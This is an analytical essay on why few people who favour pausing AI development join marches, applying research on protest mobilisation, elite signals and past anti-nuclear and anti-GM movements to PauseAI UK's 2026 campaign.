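In 1983 the Dutch peace movement held a mass demonstration against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. The social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema used it to study how sympathisers become marchers. According to the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, 74% of the people they sampled opposed the missiles and 4% went to the demonstration, or roughly one opponent in 18. That is a high turnout for a protest, since Klandermans notes that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population.

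Klandermans distinguishes consensus mobilisation, which means persuading people that a cause is right, from action mobilisation, which means getting them to do something about it. The second has several stages, and people drop out at each one. A sympathiser has to hear about the event, want to go, and then actually get there despite illness, work or a missed train. Turnout is therefore a product:

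turnout = sympathisers × share reached × share of those who want to go × share of those who get there.

For the Dutch march, 4% is 74% multiplied by the other three shares, so the product of those three is about 5.4%. We can't tell from this product alone where people dropped out. A later Dutch petition against the missiles gives a rough idea of how often people do what they intend. Of those who said they would sign, 18.2% changed their minds over the following months and 14.8% of the rest never got round to it, so about 70% signed. Fewer people probably follow through on a march, because it takes most of a day.

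The table below shows what share of the people reached must have wanted to march, for different guesses about the other two stages.

| Sympathisers reached | If 30% of willing people got there | If 50% did | If 70% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 22% | 15% |
| 75% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| 100% | 18% | 11% | 8% |

If the organisers reached at least three quarters of their sympathisers, most Dutch opponents of the missiles stayed at home because they didn't particularly want to march. If the organisers reached only half, the largest group of absentees had never heard about the march.

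### The same arithmetic for a march about AI

At the Dutch rates, about 620,000 people would march in Britain. This estimate assumes that British opinion matches American opinion, so that 21% of 55 million adults, or 11.6 million people, prefer a halt over standards alone. It also assumes that the Dutch movement reached three quarters of its sympathisers, so that 7.2% of those it reached came, and that a British campaign would do equally well on both counts. In November 2026 at most about 1,000 people marched, some 620 times fewer than the Dutch rates imply.

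Opinion can't explain a gap of that size. Counting everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast as a sympathiser raises the prediction to 1.9 million, and counting the 82% who want no smarter-than-human AI until someone can control it raises it to 2.4 million. The choice of poll changes the prediction by a factor of four. If PauseAI persuaded every adult in Britain to prefer a halt and nothing else changed, its march would grow from 1,000 people to fewer than 5,000.

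The shortfall must come from the later stages, but how much comes from each depends on how many sympathisers knew about the march beforehand.

| Sympathisers who knew about the march | Times fewer reached than at the Dutch rate | Times fewer of those reached who came |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 430 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 87 | 7 |
| 1 million | 9 | 72 |

The first row assumes that only the people who signed up to PauseAI UK in September knew about the event, and takes "tens of thousands" to mean 20,000. In that case, the campaign's problem is almost entirely that too few sympathisers knew. If a million knew, most of the problem is that they didn't want to go or didn't manage to. The two problems are equally large if about 350,000 people knew.

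Reach currently looks like the tighter limit on turnout. Newspapers mostly cover a march after it has happened, when it is too late to join, and a group with about 20 regular volunteers would struggle to reach 350,000 people in advance. But a bigger advertising budget is unlikely to fix turnout by itself. At most one in twenty of the people who signed up in September marched in November. They had sought out the movement, yet they came at a lower rate than the 7.2% assumed for Dutch opponents of the missiles who had only heard about their march. Some lived too far away, which was less of a problem in a country as small as the Netherlands. Even so, signing up on a website seems to be much more a sign of agreement than of a plan to march.

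### Hearing about a march from a friend

How people hear about a march affects whether they want to go. *Patterns of Mobilisation* (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010) reports that in a 1983 study, only people the organisers had reached attended. Flyers, posters and advertisements reached more people than friends did, but knowing someone who planned to go did far more to make people want to go.

Friends also influenced who signed the petition. People who promised to sign and then changed their minds tended to have little support for it among the people around them, while those who still meant to sign but never did tended to lack contact with others who had signed. Weak commitment to the campaign also played a part in both groups. Marketing researchers have found much the same about products, and *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) draws on their studies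 of word of mouth to examine how protest spreads.

Very large marches evidently also draw in people whom no activist knows, so not all recruitment happens through friends. Walgrave and Klandermans surveyed people in eight countries who marched on 15 February 2003 against the coming war in Iraq. About half of the marchers, and 62% of those in Britain, neither belonged to an organisation behind the demonstrations nor knew a member of one. In Belgium, the mass media did most of the recruiting for the White March, the largest demonstration the country had ever held.

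However, people with no tie to an organising group can still march with friends, as when two colleagues read about a demonstration and agree to go together. The survey also covered only people who turned up, so it can't show how many others read the same newspapers and stayed at home. And the war had been in the news for months, whereas a protest of a few hundred people gets little advance coverage, so a movement can hardly recruit through the media until it is large.

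Until then, someone has to invite people personally. PauseAI UK has about 120 people who reliably turn up. If each of them asked ten friends, they would make 1,200 invitations. If 20,000 people who had signed up did the same, they would make 200,000, though many would go to the same friends and many to people who aren't sympathetic. People who sign up may be more useful as recruiters than as marchers, if they can be persuaded to ask anyone.

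Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, followed 2,100 potential and actual participants in a Belgian climate march and found that personal networks and motivations mattered in different ways at different stages of recruitment. Organisers therefore can't rely on either alone, because very worried people may never be invited if they have no politically active friends, and people with many such friends may be invited several times and not care.

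### The neighbours of Three Mile Island

Even near a damaged nuclear reactor, most people who shared the protesters' aims did not join them. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, more than 150,000 residents temporarily left their homes. Some then formed a group to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland studied residents who agreed with the group's aims and found that only 13% had taken part in its activities.

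*Micromobilization* calls the other 87% free riders, people who would benefit from the campaign without doing any of its work. But only 5% said they didn't take part because others could do the job. About a third had never been reached, since 26% didn't know the group existed and another 8% said nobody had invited them. Another 18% were busy with family and personal matters, 9% disliked joining groups of any kind, and 5% felt politically powerless.

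The 5% figure for free-riding is probably too low, because few people will tell an interviewer that they were happy to let their neighbours do the work. The Hong Kong and German experiments showed clearer signs of it. But a third of sympathetic residents had no contact with the campaign against the reactor, even though they lived beside the most famous one in America. People worried about AI live all over the country and have no local plant to organise around.

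The 13% also suggests an upper limit on participation. These residents had experienced the accident themselves, and the group met nearby. A movement about a danger that most people know only from the news will struggle to do better, at least until something goes badly wrong.

### Worried people and angry people

Klandermans names three motives for joining a protest: people want to change their situation, act as members of a group they identify with, or express their views. Anger strengthens all three motives and makes people more likely to act on them, while fear tends to discourage people from acting.

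People who are concerned about AI don't seem very angry about it. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to choose any words that described how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Caution might lead someone to use AI more carefully, but it takes a stronger feeling to make them travel to a protest.

Group identity is weak here too. Klandermans cites overwhelming evidence that people who identify strongly with a group are more likely to protest on its behalf. Farmers who march for subsidies already think of themselves as farmers, but hardly anyone thinks of themselves as a member of the group threatened by superhuman AI, since that group is supposed to include everybody. Illustrators or call-centre workers who fear for their jobs do have a group identity, but they may not want a general halt to frontier training.

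The first motive depends on whether marching seems likely to achieve anything. A pause requires several governments to act, so a sympathiser in Leeds could reasonably conclude that one more person in Westminster won't change what happens in California or Beijing. The Dutch marchers faced the same problem. According to *Micromobilization*, sympathisers had to believe that the demonstration would have some effect, but not that it would stop the missiles. It was enough to think it might push the Dutch government to work against the arms race. Someone invited to a PauseAI march may likewise need to believe only that it would get the British government to start pressing for a treaty.

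The people most worried about AI may not be the ones protesting. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Yet most of the people at November's London march were young. Young people often have more free time and fewer obligations, which is one reason so many protesters are students. Of the volunteers who went to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters in the Freedom Summer campaign, fewer than 10% were married and only 2% were parents. But a one-day march in London requires much less commitment than a summer in Mississippi, and many pensioners are free on Saturdays. If British opinion divides by age as American opinion does, PauseAI UK is drawing most of its marchers from the least worried age group and has hardly begun to recruit from the most worried.

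### What people think other people think

People may also stay at home because they don't realise how many others agree with them. This can happen without preference falsification, where people misrepresent their views under social pressure, since they may just never discuss AI with their neighbours.

The best evidence of such a mistake comes from climate change. In 2024, the economist Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of those surveyed, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average, people thought that only 43% of others in their country would. Telling an interviewer this doesn't commit anyone to paying, so the true share who would pay is surely lower than 69%. The underestimate is still informative, because people were guessing how others would answer the same question.

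People are most likely to misjudge majority opinion when they rarely hear it, so they may judge it better on AI, where newspapers have repeatedly reported public unease. But someone could know that most people are uneasy and still believe that only eccentrics want a halt. Many Democrats may not know that 54% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. A pollster could test this cheaply by asking people for their own view and then for their guess about everyone else's.

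Correcting the mistake can change what people do, at least when the action is easy. In an experiment, Andre and colleagues told some participants how many Americans were trying to fight global warming. Those participants then gave a climate charity more of the money the researchers had provided, and the effect was strongest among people sceptical about climate change. But giving away money just received from a researcher is far easier than marching.

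Telling people how many others share their view probably affects protest differently from telling them how many others will march. Klandermans argues that low expectations of turnout are self-fulfilling, because people who think few others will come see no point in going. The field experiments in Hong Kong and Germany, however, changed people's beliefs about turnout and mostly found that they were less likely to march when they expected more others to. Telling someone that millions of others share their view of AI makes the view seem more normal without suggesting that the march already has enough people.

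That difference gives organisers a practical reason to publicise agreement rather than expected attendance. "Two thirds of the country thinks this is going too fast" gives a hesitant person some protection against friends' disapproval, while "10,000 people are coming on Saturday" may make the same person feel they don't need to go. Organisers would probably do best to publicise the level of agreement where people can see their neighbours reading about it, since correcting people's beliefs about others' views in private may achieve little, as Esenaliev and colleagues argued from the case of Kyrgyzstan.

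## What would leaders and experts have to say or do?

A famous person can tell millions of people in an afternoon that worry about AI is reasonable, which PauseAI UK's 20 or so regular volunteers can't do. Such a message should raise turnout most if it requires a sacrifice from the speaker, comes from someone unexpected and tells people where to go. In September 2026 a researcher gave up a job at Anthropic to warn the public, and the heads of four leading AI companies backed slower development. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK that month. But the executives addressed governments and each other, and their proposals gave ordinary people nothing to join.

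### How a statement can bring people out

Most people can't judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control, so they rely on those who build such systems, and a warning from a lab gives them new information. A prominent person's warning can also make a view respectable. Someone who would have been embarrassed to march with 300 strangers may feel differently once a Nobel laureate or a bishop has publicly agreed with them. John Schulman, a prominent AI researcher, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition by AI company staff, saying that it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate.

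A signal can also suggest that protest might work. When a party leader promises action on AI, sympathisers have more reason to think that someone will listen if they march. But too much encouragement could make protest less likely if people conclude that politicians are already dealing with the issue. Finally, politicians tell their supporters what position to take, which matters most on issues that voters haven't thought much about.

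A leader would raise turnout more by announcing the date and place of a march than by only arguing for the cause. Persuasion alone would add little, because too few sympathisers hear about marches beforehand.

### Why a resignation can persuade more than an essay

A warning is more persuasive if the speaker would have been unlikely to give it without good reason. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI labs are taking a serious risk with people's lives. Chief executives might issue warnings 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings also make their products sound powerful. By Bayes' rule, hearing one should raise the listener's estimate to

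0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%.

Now suppose that a particular employee would resign in protest 5% of the time if the danger were real, but only 0.5% of the time if it weren't. That resignation should raise the estimate from 20% to 71%. (All these probabilities are invented.)

However, if a company had 1,000 such employees, at least one would resign 99.3% of the time even without any danger. News that somebody had quit should then raise a listener's estimate of the probability of danger only from 20% to 20.1%. The number and seniority of the people who resign should matter much more than one dramatic exit.

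The same reasoning explains why advice from an unexpected side is persuasive. Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight's *Media Bias and Influence* (2011) found that American newspapers' endorsements influenced voters, but that a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat influenced them less than one from a neutral or right-leaning newspaper.

Many people doubt AI executives who ask for slower progress, even though they are unexpected messengers for that request. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, lists marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture (getting rules written to suit one's own company) among the motives people can reasonably suspect. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said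 that otherwise people would know their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

Sacks was hostile to the slowdown, but his challenge was fair, because the companies would have to give something up to slow down. Some of their actions have involved a sacrifice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic, by contrast, raised more than $81 billion in a record share sale on 19 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), ten weeks after its chief executive had called for a slower pace.

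### What a party leader's name does to opinion

Party leaders can greatly move opinion toward or away from a position. In a 2015 experiment, HuffPost and YouGov attributed the same position on universal health care to either Barack Obama or Donald Trump. Republican agreement was 16% with Obama's name attached and 44% with Trump's, while Democratic agreement was 82% and 46%. The experiment can't separate the effect of following one's own leader from that of recoiling from the other. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) did so with survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election. Endorsements by John McCain and Obama failed to persuade their own parties' supporters but drove the other party's supporters away.

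Real events have produced shifts too. Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in May 2012, when Maryland was heading for a referendum on it. Public Policy Polling found that support for the state's marriage law among Black voters rose from 39% before the announcement to 55% soon afterwards. The rise can't all be attributed to Obama, because the civil rights organisation NAACP also endorsed same-sex marriage that month and subsamples in state polls are small. Polls by *The Washington Post* and ABC News recorded a bigger change over missile strikes on Syria. Support among Republicans rose from 22% in 2013, when Obama proposed strikes, to 86% in 2017, when Trump had ordered them. Support among Democrats hardly moved, from 38% to 37%, so voters don't always turn against a policy when the other party's leader backs it. The two strikes also differed in ways other than which president backed them, which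 may explain part of the Republican shift.

Democratic messages on climate change seem to have repelled Republican voters gradually, over years. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that Republican voters became more sceptical of climate change after news coverage carried more messages from Democratic politicians. A pause movement could repel them in the same way if Democrats adopted it as their own. Obama has already advised the party to campaign on AI safety, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

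Polarisation might help turnout, since a march needs only a small number of committed people, who could all come from one party. But it would hurt the movement's chances of winning. A treaty to pause AI would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and so would need support from both parties.

Neither party has yet won broad trust on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue in a late September AP-NORC poll. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle it better. The poll began 11 days after Trump first rejected a slowdown, and 54% of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. Without a comparable Republican figure from before September, we can't tell whether Trump had lowered that share. The gap between the parties,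 22 points in that poll, is better to watch than the national average, which could stay the same if Democrats became more worried and Republicans less.

Arguments for a pause could still persuade Republicans despite Trump's opposition. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested arguments on 24 policy issues with about 4,500 American partisans, sometimes telling them that their own party's leader disagreed. The leaders' positions often changed people's views more than the arguments did, but the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people were told their leader disagreed.

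None of these studies measured whether anyone marched.

### Warnings before September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. The labs did not stop, and the letter did not lead to mass protests. But it probably shaped the demand of PauseAI, which began in May 2023 and at first also set its limit at GPT-4. That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

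Religious leaders can reach people who ignore technology news. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI was one reason for his choice of name. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and the new pope said AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour, though he did not ask for a pause.

In October 2025, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further than its earlier letter and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

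The lab employees' petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government only to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research. The request was easy to sign because it committed no company to slowing down, but many of the signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, were criticising a race their own employers were in.

### September 2026

On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Newton says the post drew 159 million views. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

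Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 3,800-word essay published on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models (quoted in Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk agreed within an hour, Altman soon after midday and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening.

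They asked for less than PauseAI does, and they attached conditions. Amodei wanted outside evaluators with offices, badges and laptops inside each leading lab, coordination through democratic governments, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian ones. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting the evaluators in. But Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

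Trump answered on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying on 26 September, after a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He compared the fears to "hoaxes" such as global warming and said he would rather not cooperate with China on AI while America was ahead. He was still praising the riches that AI would bring three days after the midterm elections, in which his party lost seats, according to Porter (2026) in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*.

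The split in Congress was less clear. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, wanted immediate action to slow development. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but told people not to panic and warned against losing America's edge over China. Superville and Tang note that neither offered concrete steps. Senator Bernie Sanders did, pushing to pause development and outlaw the most advanced systems.

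Two more warnings came in November. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. An essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that a runaway acceleration in AI could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

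### Did people respond?

| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FLI letter | PauseAI founded in May; two people at its first London protest |
| May 2025 | Pope Leo XIV | No data on protest or sign-ups |
| October 2025 | FLI statement | About 300 at a joint London march four months later |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | No data on sign-ups |
| 9–12 September 2026 | Coxon, Hubinger and the chief executives | Tens of thousands of PauseAI UK sign-ups; two dozen at a San Francisco rally |
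| 13–26 September 2026 | Trump's rejections | No data that separate their effect |
| November 2026 | Christiano; Qiushi | No data |
| 18 November 2026 | Statement criticising Anthropic | Record London march three days later |

Only the September warnings drew a clear public response, and it was mostly online. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, which a member of the public wrote on 10 September, opens by expressing horror at that day's news of the Anthropic researchers' warnings. It had 645 signatures eight days later. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which also cited the chief executives, had 29,455 by late October. The Care2 total is about one signature for every 5,400 views of Coxon's post. One person can account for several views, and many viewers lived outside the United States, but the ratio gives an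 idea of how rarely attention leads to even the easiest kind of action.

Campaigners also protested outside Downing Street on 16 September, days after Hubinger's warning. The San Francisco rally the next day, a Thursday, drew only two dozen people, although it was in the labs' home city and in the most favourable week the movement had ever had. In London, November's turnout was at most 270 people higher than PauseAI UK's earlier growth rate implied, and on the lower press estimates perhaps no higher, so September's news can account for little of it.

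The Center for AI Safety published a statement three days before the November march and one day before Anthropic's share sale. More than 1,000 people eventually signed it, including Nobel laureates. But the statement can't have contributed much to the march, because three days is too short a time to organise a record march.

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in September. Voters' priorities changed much less. The economy, health care and the war with Iran were still the top issues in Gallup's late-October poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

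The warnings may have reached younger people first. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that older voters were more concerned, but AP-NORC later found that adults under 30 were more worried about AI's development than those over 60. The polls asked different questions, so this is only weak evidence of a shift, but it would fit the young crowd in London. It also weakens the idea that PauseAI UK recruits from the least worried age group.

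### When leaders disagree with each other

Political scientists have long argued that movements grow when elites are divided. In *Power in Movement* (1994), Sidney Tarrow counted such divisions among the openings that encourage people to act. A split gives protesters allies inside the system and reason to think the government might change course.

September was an unusually good test of the theory. The heads of the biggest AI companies publicly disagreed with the president, with Meta and with much of Silicon Valley, and the two parties' leaders in the House wanted different things. Email sign-ups jumped, as the theory predicts, but large crowds did not follow. September is evidence, at most, that a split among elites makes people willing to sign up by email.

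Causation may also run the other way. Berkowitz suggests that, 51 days before the midterms, legislators had noticed they could gain politically by cracking down on AI, and that companies wanted to avoid rules written by others. If so, public unease had helped divide the elites before their division brought anyone new into the movement. A split that began for an unrelated reason, such as a feud between two companies, would be a cleaner test.

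Although leaders were divided, supporters of a pause had few allies in power. Apart from Sanders, hardly any of the leaders involved wanted a full stop. Several favoured guardrails or a slower pace, and no major party had committed to a pause.

### "We will if they will"

Conditional endorsements could weaken a movement. If Amodei and Altman say they will slow down once others do, a worried person may wait to see whether they manage it. The same promises could also help by giving marchers something precise to demand, and Stop the AI Race had been asking for almost exactly this kind of pledge. People who stayed away from the September rally in San Francisco, five days after the executives spoke, may have been waiting to see what the companies did, but they could equally have been at work.

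Roussel and colleagues offer a way to tell when a conditional promise is more than an excuse. In their model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They score a safe win as 1 and a catastrophe as −C, so C measures how bad losing control would be relative to the value of winning safely.

In a version simple enough to work out by hand, the two countries are equally capable, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and a country that races alone wins 90% of the time. Catastrophe is possible only if the winner raced, and it hurts both countries. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

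| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

Whatever the rival does, racing is better if C is below about 2 and pausing is better if C is above about 22. Between those values, each country does best by copying the other. A leader in that range who says "we will if they will" is telling the truth, but both countries can keep racing indefinitely because neither trusts the other to stop.

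Roussel and colleagues' full model also covers the case where one country is ahead. The country ahead may then prefer to pause while the one behind is tempted to race to catch up, and the pressure to race is greatest when the two are almost level. Two of the paper's authors work with FLI, which organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and the conclusion that a pause can serve a country's own interest suits FLI's campaign. That doesn't affect the model's logic, but the size of C is a matter of judgement, and Trump evidently puts it close to zero.

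Amodei sees America's lead in AI as time to work on safety, while Trump sees it as something to protect. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had already taken Trump's side after the 2025 statement. It pointed out that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

The argument that China would not pause discourages potential marchers, so the Qiushi essay could help the movement more than another warning from California. It comes from the country that is assumed not to care, although an essay takes little effort and China has not offered to stop. If Beijing proposed inspections, the companies' condition would look achievable, and protesters could march against one government's refusal to negotiate. Trump's refusal to cooperate already gives American protesters a clear target.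 Organizers could recruit from the 67% of Americans who disapprove of his handling of AI, but relying on them would make the cause look like a Democratic one.

### Money on the other side

Industry spending sends politicians a costly signal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it considers excessive AI regulation. This sum is over 160 times what PauseAI has raised since it began. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law.

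Such a fund can be effective without changing many votes. A legislator who has seen a colleague attacked with millions of dollars of advertising may keep quiet about AI, so sympathisers never hear an ally speak. This would be an example among politicians of what Kuran calls preference falsification. The spending could also backfire, since it gives campaigners a visible opponent and may turn people's worry into anger.

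The companies are divided here as well. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was a bigger commitment than signing a statement, but voters who already suspect AI companies of writing their own rules may see it as another attempt to buy influence over those rules. No study has yet measured whether either side's money made anyone more or less likely to protest.

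## What set off the movements that halted a technology?

In September 2026, a resignation and a run of warnings brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups but few marchers. Accidents and scares have sometimes had a greater effect. Europe stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops two and a half years after a scare about beef, and Germany began closing reactors within days of a nuclear disaster in Japan. Activists call a sudden shock that makes many people ready to act at once a trigger event. In both cases, campaigners had been organising for more than ten years before the shock made them powerful.

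### The beef scare and the first GM soybeans

GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, usually so that the plant survives weedkiller or poisons insects. Green parties and environmental groups had campaigned against the technology in Europe since the 1980s, when most people had never heard of it.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, had offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger on camera. Later in 1996, the first American GM soybeans reached Europe, mixed in with ordinary ones, and Greenpeace activists met the ships at the ports. News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, followed in February 1997.

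BSE and Dolly had nothing to do with GM crops, but BSE had made shoppers distrust official assurances about food safety, and officials were now saying GM soya was safe. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Scientific bodies have since repeatedly found approved GM foods safe to eat, so an event can trigger a movement whether or not the fear is justified.

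Few of these people marched. About 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM products in April 1997, but no GM protest of the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands. A crowd that size gathered in the French town of Millau in June 2000 for the trial of farmers who had dismantled a McDonald's, but by then Europe had approved no new GM crop for 20 months, and the farmers' main grievance was American tariffs on their cheese.

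The campaigners had more success with supermarkets. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in March 1998, and the other big chains followed by the spring of 1999. The chains gave up little, because they could buy non-GM soya instead. Activists also destroyed test plots, which made research more expensive, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

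National governments then halted new approvals of GM crops. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize in early 1997 although the EU had approved it. Green parties entered the French government that June and the German one in October 1998, when the EU granted its last approval for years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes among EU ministers, and 26 were enough to stop ministers approving a crop. The European Commission could legally have granted approvals without the ministers, but it didn't until May 2004, when it ended the moratorium by letting in a type of GM sweetcorn.

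Five of fifteen governments could hold up GM crops because nobody could sell them in Europe without approval. But an American lab does not need permission to train a more powerful AI model, so five sympathetic European governments could not stop it by refusing to vote.

### Why the same campaign failed in the United States

American farmers began planting the same crops in 1996, and American campaigners also had a trigger event. In September 2000, they found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products and StarLink's maker withdrew it, but regulators kept approving other GM crops.

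In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a set of case studies of protests against technologies, Harrison (2023) argues that Europe's national governments responded to public opinion more readily than the US Food and Drug Administration did. Greens also sat in some European cabinets but not in the US cabinet. US federal agencies decided for the whole country, so no state could start a national blockade as Austria and its allies had. American regulators had suffered no scandal like BSE, and the United States didn't find its first infected cow until December 2003. These differences all existed at once, so nobody can say which mattered most.

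American campaigners won some fights where buyers had an alternative. McDonald's stopped buying GM potatoes, and in 2004 Monsanto shelved its GM wheat after farmers worried about losing customers abroad.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The American movement against nuclear power was drawing crowds before its trigger event, the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. Police arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in May 1977, and up to 20,000 came to a legal rally there in June 1978. Thirty-nine days after the accident, at least 65,000 people marched in Washington, and about 200,000 rallied in New York in September 1979. In national polls, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the accident.

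American utilities ordered no more reactors for decades after 1979, but orders had already fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, the year before the accident. Construction costs and interest rates had risen, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected. Protesters added to the costs by fighting plants in court and at licensing hearings, so the effects of protest and economics cannot be fully separated. The local campaign was strongest at Three Mile Island, but the undamaged reactor there restarted in 1985.

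The Chernobyl explosion in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 had clearer effects in Europe. Two weeks later, between 150,000 and 200,000 people marched in Rome. In a referendum in November 1987, about 80% of Italian voters rejected the state's power to impose a nuclear plant on an unwilling town, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. In the United States, approval of new plants dropped to 34%.

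The Chernobyl accident changed German nuclear policy through political parties, and the change took 14 years. West Germany kept its reactors running, but in August 1986 the Social Democrats, one of its two main parties, adopted a policy of phasing them out. They could do little about it until they formed a government with the Greens in 1998. In 2000 that government agreed with the power companies to close the plants gradually.

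### Fukushima and the German phase-out

Angela Merkel's government reversed German nuclear policy in the autumn of 2010 and let reactors run for an average of 12 more years. Opponents had already formed a human chain of about 120,000 people in April 2010, and they planned another, from Stuttgart to the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant, for 12 March 2011. The earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan the day before, and about 60,000 people joined the chain.

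On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension, and the next day the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. About 250,000 people marched in four cities on 26 March, by the organisers' count. A day later the Greens doubled their vote to 24% in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953. Parliament voted by 513 to 79 on 30 June to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

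Merkel gave way 12 days before the largest demonstration, so that demonstration can't have caused her decision. The human chain and decades of earlier protest may have helped, but she faced an election in less than two weeks that she was likely to lose. Costs largely explain why Americans stopped ordering reactors, but they don't explain Germany's decision, because the reactors it closed were making money. Harrison reports that the extension would have brought power companies around €73 billion in extra profit, and one of them, Vattenfall, sought €4.7 billion in compensation.

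Japan suffered the disaster itself and also had large protests. A rally in Tokyo in July 2012 drew 75,000 people according to the police and 170,000 according to the organisers. But that December voters put the Liberal Democrats, who favoured nuclear power, back in office, and reactors began restarting in earnest in 2015. Japan had no anti-nuclear party strong enough to frighten the government.

### How long a shock has to last

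In a threshold model, a trigger event lowers many people's thresholds at once. Someone who would normally join only a crowd of at least 10,000 might join one of 2,000 in the week after an accident, but the effect usually wears off.

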